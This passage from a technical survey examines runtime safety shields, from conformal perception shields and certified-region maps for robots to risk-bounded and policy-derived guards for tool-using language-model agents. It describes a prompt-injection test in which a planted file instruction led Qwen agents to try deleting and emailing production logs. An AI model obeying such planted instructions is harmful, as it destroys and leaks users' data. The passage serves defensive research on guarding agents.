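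Cameras add another source of error, because a neural network has to infer the robot's state from an image. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with conformal prediction, which replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. For each calibration image, whose true state is known, the method computes a score that is high if the network considered that state unlikely. It then chooses a cut-off high enough to include the true state for the required share of these images, such as 95%.

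The conformal shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Suppose an aircraft follows the centre line of a taxiway, and steering left is unsafe only at the left edge. The shield allows steering left if the set contains only "centre", but blocks it if the set also contains "left edge".

Scarbro and colleagues tested this with a simulated wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft. The network had to distinguish 15 combinations of position and heading. With 95% sets, the robot generally left the taxiway less often than with a shield that used only the network's best answer. Raising the level to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further but made the sets larger, so the robot got stuck more often because no action was safe in every state in the set. At these levels, it was less likely to complete its run than with the single-answer shield. Getting stuck may be less of a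 problem for a robot that can stop and take another picture than for an aircraft in motion.

Even 95% sets miss the true state an average of 1.5 times in a run of 30 images. However, a miss leads to an unsafe action only if that action is safe in all the listed states but unsafe in the true one.

Errors can also accumulate when perception is perfect. If the shield accepts a failure risk of up to $\lambda$ per action, Scarbro and colleagues bound the risk over $n$ steps by

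$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^n,$$

provided that the robot starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest setting they tested, the bound after 30 steps is 96%. The actual risk may be much lower, but this theorem doesn't show it.

They leave the proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the 95% guarantee holds only for new images from the same distribution as the calibration images. They collected their images by placing the robot at random positions, but a moving robot may visit some positions much more often than others. Suppose the sets miss the true state for 1% of images from the centre and 20% from the edge. If 5% of calibration images come from the edge, the overall miss rate is about 2%. If a new policy spends half its time at the edge, the rate rises to 10.5%, even with the same network and camera.

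In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) avoid this problem by estimating error rates separately for each true state. How often the network reports "centre" when the robot is at the left edge, for instance, doesn't depend on how often the robot goes there. They calculate a confidence interval for each of these frequencies. Their shield then considers every probability distribution over the robot's possible states that fits these intervals and the readings so far. It allows an action only if the action is safe with the required probability under every one of these distributions.

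This guarantee still requires exact dynamics, and the real error rates must lie within the intervals. Fog that makes the network much less accurate could push the rates outside them. The sound version of the method also didn't scale to the largest test models. A sampling-based version did scale, but it has no soundness proof.

### A policy that changes after verification

The map applies only to the network that was verified. Suppose further training changes the one-dimensional policy from $0.5x + 0.1$ to $0.5x + 0.15$. The policy is now unsafe at distances below 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the old map marks only [0, 0.25] as uncertified, the policy runs without a shield at 0.28, where it steps 0.29 and hits the wall. Compressing the network for a smaller chip can have the same effect.

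The shield doesn't depend on the network's weights, so after the weights change, the system can consult the shield at every step until a new map is ready. A builder could store a checksum of the weights with the map and have the system start these checks automatically when the checksum doesn't match the current weights.

The new map can start from the old boxes. The verifier can recheck each certified box against the new network and move it to the uncertified list unless the answer is UNSAT. This skips the splitting step but not verification, which takes far longer. Incremental verification is meant to shorten the verification step. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes several tools that reuse intermediate results from one network to analyse a further-trained version. The savings depend on the problem. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned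 Conflicts* (2026) instead keeps the network fixed and reuses results between related queries. This might speed up the original mapping, where the verifier checks many boxes for the same network.

### How much sampling guarantees

When a builder certifies boxes by sampling, as Corsi and colleagues did for Mapless Navigation, the policy may break the property at some inputs in $C$, where the system doesn't consult the shield. Corsi, Kim and Fox call a certified region $(\delta, \rho)$-safe if, with probability at least $\delta$, at most a fraction $\rho$ of its volume is unsafe. In simulation, they aim for $\rho$ = 0.5% and $\delta$ = 99.99%, with 3,500 samples per box.

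The reported values for the physical robot are 100 samples, $\rho$ = 0.5% and $\delta$ = 97.6%. These are inconsistent, because by ε-ProVe's sampling formula, 100 samples give a confidence of only $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$, even for a single box. Either the sample size or the confidence is probably wrong.

A small unsafe volume can still pose a large risk, because the robot visits some inputs more often than others. Suppose 0.1% of the certified volume is unsafe, and that part corresponds to the area in front of a charging station, where the robot spends 10% of its time. The policy then breaks its rule in 10% of all steps.

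Corsi, Kim and Fox describe this concentration with an occupancy density. If the whole input space has volume 1 and the robot's visits are spread evenly, the density is 1 everywhere. If the robot spends half its time in 5% of the volume, the average density there is 10. Let $d$ be the highest density anywhere, $V$ the certified volume, $T$ the number of steps and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible return of a run. They prove three upper bounds, of which the first holds with probability at least $\delta$. The last column uses $\rho = 0.005$, $d = 10$, $V = 0.8$ and $T = 500$:

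| Quantity | Upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with a violation | $\rho\, d\, V$ | 4% |
| Share of steps in the uncertified region | $d\,(1 - V)$ | 200% |
| Reward lost through shielding | $T\, d\,(1 - V)\, R_{\max}$ | $1{,}000\, R_{\max}$ |

The first two have short proofs. The robot's time in a region is the density summed over the region's volume, so it can't exceed $d$ times that volume. The unsafe part of the certified region has a volume of at most $\rho V$, which gives the bound on violations. In the example, that bound is $0.005 \cdot 10 \cdot 0.8 = 0.04$, which allows an average of 20 unsafe steps in a run of 500.

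The activation bound is $10 \cdot 0.2 = 2$. The share of steps cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about how often the system will consult the shield. With $d = 10$, the builder would need to certify more than 90% of the volume to get a useful bound.

The reward bound is even looser because it counts a loss of up to the full return of a run for every step in the uncertified region. The density can't be below 1 everywhere, so $d$ is at least 1. Even with $d = 1$, the bound allows a loss of three times the maximum return in the simplest task, where 99.4% of the volume is certified. In one indoor task with 78.9% certified, it allows a loss of more than 100 times the maximum return. The proof also assumes that changing one action can't reduce the return by more than $R_{\max}$. This holds if returns are never negative, but these tasks subtract points for every step and collision.

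The density $d$ also differs between the bounds, because the violation bound uses visits by the shielded policy and the other two use visits by the unshielded policy. A collision may end an unshielded run soon after the robot enters the uncertified region, but a shielded robot may get stuck beside the wall and use the shield for the rest of the run. The activation bound can therefore underestimate how often the deployed system uses its shield.

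The paper reports no value for $d$, which may not be finite. In a fixed arena, the indoor robot's position and heading determine all 11 lidar readings. The readings it can encounter therefore form a surface with at most three dimensions in an 11-dimensional space, and that surface has zero volume. Sensor noise spreads the readings out and can make $d$ finite, but $d$ may still be very large. In principle, the unsafe 0.5% of the certified volume could contain most of the readings the robot receives.

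A formal proof for every certified box avoids this problem, because a region without unsafe inputs causes no violations no matter how often the robot visits it. The activation and reward bounds would still depend on $d$.

If verification would take too long, the builder can measure the risk by consulting the shield at every step of test runs and counting the runs in which it changes an action in the certified region. If this happens in none of 3,000 independent runs, the builder can be 95% confident that it would happen in at most about 0.1% of runs under the same conditions. Each change in the certified region is a new counterexample, and the builder can correct the map by moving the box where it occurred to the uncertified list.

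## Shields for foundation-model robots and tool-using agents

A map of certified regions requires a network small enough to analyse. In the 2024 study, Corsi and colleagues used two hidden layers of 16 units for Particle World and two of 32 for Mapless Navigation, which gives networks with about 500 and 1,400 weights. Foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of text or images, are far bigger. Even SmolVLA, a small one for robots, has a version with about 256 million weights. Large inputs are also a problem. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and halving the range of each number once would produce $2^{196{,}608}$ boxes.

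A robot builder can avoid this problem by letting a second, much smaller network choose the action and verifying only that network. For agents that act through software, another option is to leave the model unverified and calculate what could go wrong with the actions it is allowed to take.

### A small network that chooses the action

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* describes FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), an architecture that divides the robot's policy into a controller and a safety module. The controller, which contains the foundation model, receives a camera image and an instruction such as "navigate to the red target", and outputs a context vector, a list of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. The safety module, a network with two layers of 32 units, uses the context vector and readings from dedicated safety sensors, such as a lidar, to choose the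 robot's action.

A safety property for this module has the form

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_S(s, z) \notin A_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1, 1]^{d},$$

where $s$ is the sensor reading, $z$ is the context vector with $d$ numbers, $\pi_S$ is the safety module and $R$ is a dangerous set of readings. For an indoor robot, $R$ could contain all readings with an obstacle within 0.2 metres ahead, and $A_{\text{unsafe}}$ the action "forward". Because the property covers every context, it holds even if the controller mistakes a wall for a doorway. The context has to be bounded because the verification method can only search a bounded region.

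This design also lets a builder retrain or replace the controller without making a new map, provided the safety module's weights and the bounds on the context stay the same.

Corsi, Kim and Fox certify the safety module with an extended version of ε-ProVe and don't report rechecking it with an exact verifier. "Every context" therefore means that random sampling found no violation, but a foundation model's outputs aren't random. Suppose a controller tends to produce contexts in which all 64 numbers are above 0.9 or below −0.9. A uniformly random context has this property with probability $10^{-64}$, so 3,500 samples per box would almost certainly not include one. The safety module has the same hidden layers as the Mapless Navigation network, so an exact recheck may be feasible, at least for the shorter context vectors.

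### Four controllers in simulation

Corsi, Kim and Fox tested FEARL on three simulated tasks. In Playground, an agent moves around a square arena. The indoor task uses a wheeled robot, the Stretch 2, and the outdoor task uses a four-legged robot, the Unitree GO2. The indoor task has two versions, one with a custom controller and one with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and instructions into robot actions.

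| Task | Controller | Safety reading | Numbers in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | BERT and a vision transformer | position | 64 |
| Indoor, custom | language model and vision transformer | 11 lidar distances | 12 |
| Indoor, VLA | SmolVLA | 11 lidar distances | 16 |
| Outdoor | vision transformer | position and heading | 128 |

In the custom indoor version, the 12 numbers have fixed meanings, such as the positions of the three possible targets. In the other versions, the controller learns what to encode. For SmolVLA, a small added network takes the model's last internal representation before its action output and converts it into the context. The safety module therefore replaces the part that would normally choose the action.

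The results, averaged over three training seeds, were:

| Task | Volume certified by sampling | Mapping time | Violations without / with shield | Success without / with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 78.9% | 25 min | 1.3% / 0 | 73.1% / 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA | 91.2% | 45 min | 2.7% / 0 | 80.1% / 68.2% | 1.13% |
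| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 1.6% / 0 | 89.6% / 87.2% | 0.74% |

The shield eliminated the recorded violations in every task. If each figure represents 300 runs, zero violations is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%, so each task provides modest evidence.

The VLA version's performance fell by almost 12 percentage points, although Corsi, Kim and Fox describe the losses as small. The shield replaced nine times as many of the VLA version's actions as the custom version's, even though the VLA version had a larger certified volume and both used the same robot and rules.

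The rules might explain part of the loss. The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, but it can't stop or reverse. One rule forbids both turning left and driving forward when the two rays at 18° and 36° to the left read at most 0.2 metres. Another forbids both turning right and driving forward when the matching rays on the right read at most 0.2 metres. If the robot faces a wall 0.15 metres away, these rays read about 0.16 and 0.19 metres on both sides, so the rules forbid all three actions.

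The robot can follow every rule and still reach a position where it has no permitted action. At 0.2 metres from the wall, the rays at 18° read 0.21 metres, so the rules still permit driving forward. One step of up to 0.063 metres can then take the robot to about 0.14 metres, which is such a position. The specification is therefore unrealizable as printed. The paper doesn't explain what the shield does in this situation. If it stops the robot, some of the lost runs may have ended in front of a wall. The outdoor rules never forbid turning, so the outdoor robot always has a permitted action.

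### Transfer to a physical robot

Corsi, Kim and Fox also tested a version of the indoor policy on a real Stretch 2 in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, without retraining it. This version had no overhead image of the arena, and its map certified 77.1% of the input space. The robot reached its target in 11 of 18 runs with the shield and 11 of 18 without it. It had five collisions in the runs without the shield and none in the runs with it.

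If the shield made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the shield helps. It is weak evidence of how safe the shielded robot is, because zero collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

In one failure, the tracking system reported a wrong position and the robot lost its way to the target, but it continued to avoid obstacles because the shield relied on a separate sensor, the lidar. However, the lidar readings lag because the software averages three to five scans, taken ten times per second, to reduce noise. With five scans, the average is about 0.2 seconds old. At the simulated robot's top speed of 0.25 metres per second, an obstacle ahead is therefore 5 centimetres closer than measured, a quarter of the 0.2-metre threshold in the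 rules.

### Rules that depend on the camera

FEARL can only enforce rules that a designer can write in terms of the safety sensors' readings. Corsi, Kim and Fox give the example of a robot that shouldn't place a glass cup near the edge of a table. A lidar can measure the distance to the edge but can't identify glass. The controller may recognise the cup, but a learned context vector has no fixed entry for "glass", so the designer can't define the dangerous region $R$.

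Adding such an entry would solve only part of the problem. The verifier could prove that the safety module never places an object near the edge when the "glass" entry is high, but if the controller fails to recognise a glass cup, the entry is low and the proof doesn't apply. The guarantee would therefore depend on the foundation model's perception, which nobody has verified.

### Agents that act through software tools

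A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software functions, such as those that read a file or send an email, and using the results to choose its next call. Some calls, such as deleting a database, are irreversible. The model is too large to verify, and its developer may replace it within months. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) therefore analyses the environment instead of the model.

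An engineer selects a few yes/no facts to represent the agent's whole transcript, such as "the agent is in a protected directory" or "the user has confirmed the change". Each combination of answers is a state. The actions are types of tool calls, plus HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. A shield $D$ lists the permitted actions in each state, which always include HALT.

The quantity of interest is $V_k(s)$, the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ more calls from state $s$, whatever the agent does within the shield's limits. It equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In other states, $V_0$ is 0, and for larger $k$

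$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose one permitted call causes harm 1% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, while all other calls are harmless. The worst agent repeats that call, so over ten calls the probability of harm is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$.

### A bound from ordinary logs

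In practice, $P$ is unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs of earlier tasks and allow for error. For a call with $m$ possible outcomes and $n$ recorded uses, the estimated probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total of up to

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln\frac{(2^m - 2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $R$ is the number of state–action pairs and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that any of these error bounds is wrong. The calculation then assumes the worst probabilities within this distance, which means shifting up to $\beta/2$ from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous.

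With two outcomes, 4,000 uses, 100 pairs and $\delta$ = 5%, $\beta$ is about 0.064. If a call caused harm in 1% of its recorded uses, the calculation uses a harm rate of 4.2%. Over ten calls, this raises the bound on the probability of harm from 9.6% to 35%, which could make the shield forbid the call.

The number $n$ must be fixed before anyone looks at the logs, and the method counts only the first $n$ recorded uses of each call. Otherwise, earlier outcomes could influence how much data each estimate uses. If a call has fewer than $n$ recorded uses, the method assumes the worst outcome on a list that the engineer supplies. The logs therefore don't need to contain any accidents, but the guarantee fails if the engineer leaves a possible outcome off the list.

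If the final bound is at most $\varepsilon$, then with confidence $1 - \delta$, every agent that obeys the shield causes harm with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per task. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so a developer can replace the model without recalculating the bound. It requires four further assumptions:

- The chosen facts include everything from the past that affects what a call does next.
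- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state can't become safe again.
- The agent can always stop safely.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever model makes the call.

These assumptions can fail in ordinary software. For instance, stopping halfway through a database migration may cause damage. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands is also hard to model as one action, because its effect depends on the command. The engineer would have to define classes of commands, such as "read" and "delete", and classify each command correctly.

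The first assumption is the hardest to check. Baheri and Wei prove that if the outcome probabilities vary with the history by a total of up to $\eta$, the bound over $T$ calls rises by at most $T\eta/2$. For ten calls, an $\eta$ of 0.01 can add 5 percentage points. They also tested logs from their file-system experiment for such dependence and found none that was statistically significant. The largest difference they measured, 0.084, was within the range of chance, but a real difference of that size could add 42 percentage points over ten calls. The test can expose a poor choice of facts, as it did when they deliberately removed the fact about user confirmation, but it can't show that a choice is good enough.

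### Forbidding one action at a time

A shield that permits only HALT meets any risk limit but prevents all work. Baheri and Wei's algorithm instead starts with every action permitted. If the bound on risk exceeds the limit, the algorithm examines the actions that the worst permitted agent would take. If forbidding one of them would bring the bound below the limit, it forbids that one. Otherwise, it forbids the action whose removal reduces risk most relative to how often a competent agent needs it. It then recalculates the bound and repeats until the bound meets the limit.

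When choosing which actions to forbid, the algorithm considers how often an agent needs each one. In a test on a 7 × 7 grid with a dangerous block in the middle, it forbids moves into the block, which a competent agent doesn't need, and leaves a route around it. Minimizing only the number of prohibitions might have confined the agent to its starting corner. The algorithm also tries to keep the goal reachable but doesn't guarantee this.

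On the grid, moves go wrong with probability 16%, and the exact risk is known. With logs from 12,000 episodes and a risk limit of 10%, the algorithm found a shield with a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. The bound was valid but eight times the true risk. The shield forbade 50.5% of state–action pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5% if the method could have used all the recorded data. Baheri and Wei repeated the procedure on 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sample sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

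Their second environment is a simulated file system where the agent has to make an authorised change to a production file. It can cause harm by changing permissions before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs contain 4,000 episodes of a careful agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei compared shields built from these logs, with a risk limit of 5%:

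| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first shield assigns zero probability to unseen accidents. Its certificate is wrong because the careful agent's logs contain no information about careless actions.

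### Language models behind the shield

Baheri and Wei then replaced the careful agent with small Qwen2.5 language models without changing the shield. In 39 of 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them to someone. The shield blocked forbidden calls and asked the model to choose again, halting after the fourth refusal in a row. With the models' random sampling switched off, the results were:

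| Agent | Unsafe episodes without / with shield | Success without / with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% / 0% | 99.3% / 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% / 0% | 3.3% / 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% / 0% | 55.3% / 55.3% |

The largest model was unsafe only when attacked, and the attack succeeded in 31 of 39 episodes. The shield prevented all of these by blocking the deletion. The middle model succeeded more often with the shield because it had been changing permissions too early. When the shield blocked that call, the model obtained the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden call until the shield halted it, so it was safe but never finished the task.

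None of the 1,050 episodes, including those from three further runs with random sampling, was unsafe. This supports the claim that one shield can serve several models, but all the models were tested in the same small environment, with five tools besides HALT and hazards the engineer already knew. A more capable model wouldn't weaken the guarantee as long as the assumptions held, but it might be better at finding effects the engineer had left out.

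### Rules extracted from written policies

Baheri and Wei's engineer defines the unsafe states by hand. In Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, a language model extracts the rules from policy documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook. One rule from the handbook of GitLab, a software company, is

$$\text{confidential} \wedge \neg\,\text{authorised} \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{delete}.$$

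The language model GPT-4o writes the rules in temporal logic, makes vague ones more concrete and merges duplicates. Human experts may then correct them. ShieldAgent groups the rules by action, so it checks only the rules relevant to the current call. At runtime, language models and other tools determine whether statements such as "the user is authorised" are true, and a program checks each rule.

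A violated rule doesn't automatically block the action. Some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too many safe actions, so each rule $r$ has a learned weight $\theta_r$. ShieldAgent gives the situation with the action, and the same situation without it, a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r \text{ satisfied}} \theta_r\Big),$$

and permits the action if the first probability exceeds the second by at least a chosen threshold.

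Suppose the threshold is 0 and the rule above has weight 2. For an unauthorised deletion of confidential data, the score is $e^0 = 1$ with the action and $e^2 \approx 7.4$ without it, so ShieldAgent blocks the call. If another rule with weight 3 requires the deletion, the scores become $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and ShieldAgent permits it. Weighting rules can resolve conflicts in a policy, but no single rule is then guaranteed to hold.

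Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded web tasks, half of them safe and half unsafe. It classified 90.4% correctly when the attack targeted the agent's memory and 91.7% when it manipulated the web page, with false alarm rates of 5.6% and 4.0%. If the tasks for each type of attack were also half safe and half unsafe, ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. Each check took just over 30 seconds on average, about half the time taken by GuardAgent, an earlier guard based on a language model.

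ShieldAgent also improved a live web agent's behaviour, but many violations remained. The share of successful runs that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab tasks and from 67.9% to 80.5% on map tasks. These results are evidence about the tested attacks, but they don't bound the probability of harm.

*MENTOR* (2026) also starts from written documents, in this case procedural manuals. It combines rules about the order of steps with logical constraints on the arguments of tool calls. It blocks calls that violate the manual and advises the agent on how to continue.

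### Using verification failures to build a guard

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses failed proofs to build a guard for tool-using agents. A language model turns a written safety request into a Python function that permits or denies actions, together with a contract of conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. The function must first pass automatically generated tests. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, then tries to prove that the function obeys the contract. If the proof fails, the language model receives a counterexample or an error trace and revises the code. The loop stops when the proof succeeds or after a fixed number of attempts, so a builder must check whether the proof succeeded.

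As in the refinement of a fallback controller, the finished proof covers only the guard's code, not the agent.

The methods differ in how they use verification failures and in what their guarantees assume:

| Method | Role of verification failures | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEARL | Sampled violations determine where the robot consults its shield | Limited unsafe volume, with stated confidence | Correct sensors and rules; a safe action always exists |
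| Baheri and Wei | A failed risk check determines which actions to forbid | Limited probability of harm per task, with stated confidence | Complete facts and outcome lists; safe stopping; same environment |
| ShieldAgent | None | None; measured accuracy only | Accuracy carries over from the tests to new tasks |
| VeriGuard | Counterexamples help to correct the guard's code | The code obeys its contract | The contract expresses the request; the code receives correct inputs |

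The assumption that inputs are correct is hard to meet when a guard depends on a language model. In Miculicich and colleagues' experiments, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the arguments of the verified function. If the model wrongly marks a user as having permission, the function can permit a forbidden action without violating its contract. ShieldAgent has the same weakness when it checks whether a user is authorised. A builder can reduce this risk by reading such facts directly from the system that stores them, such as an access-control database, instead of inferring them from the conversation.
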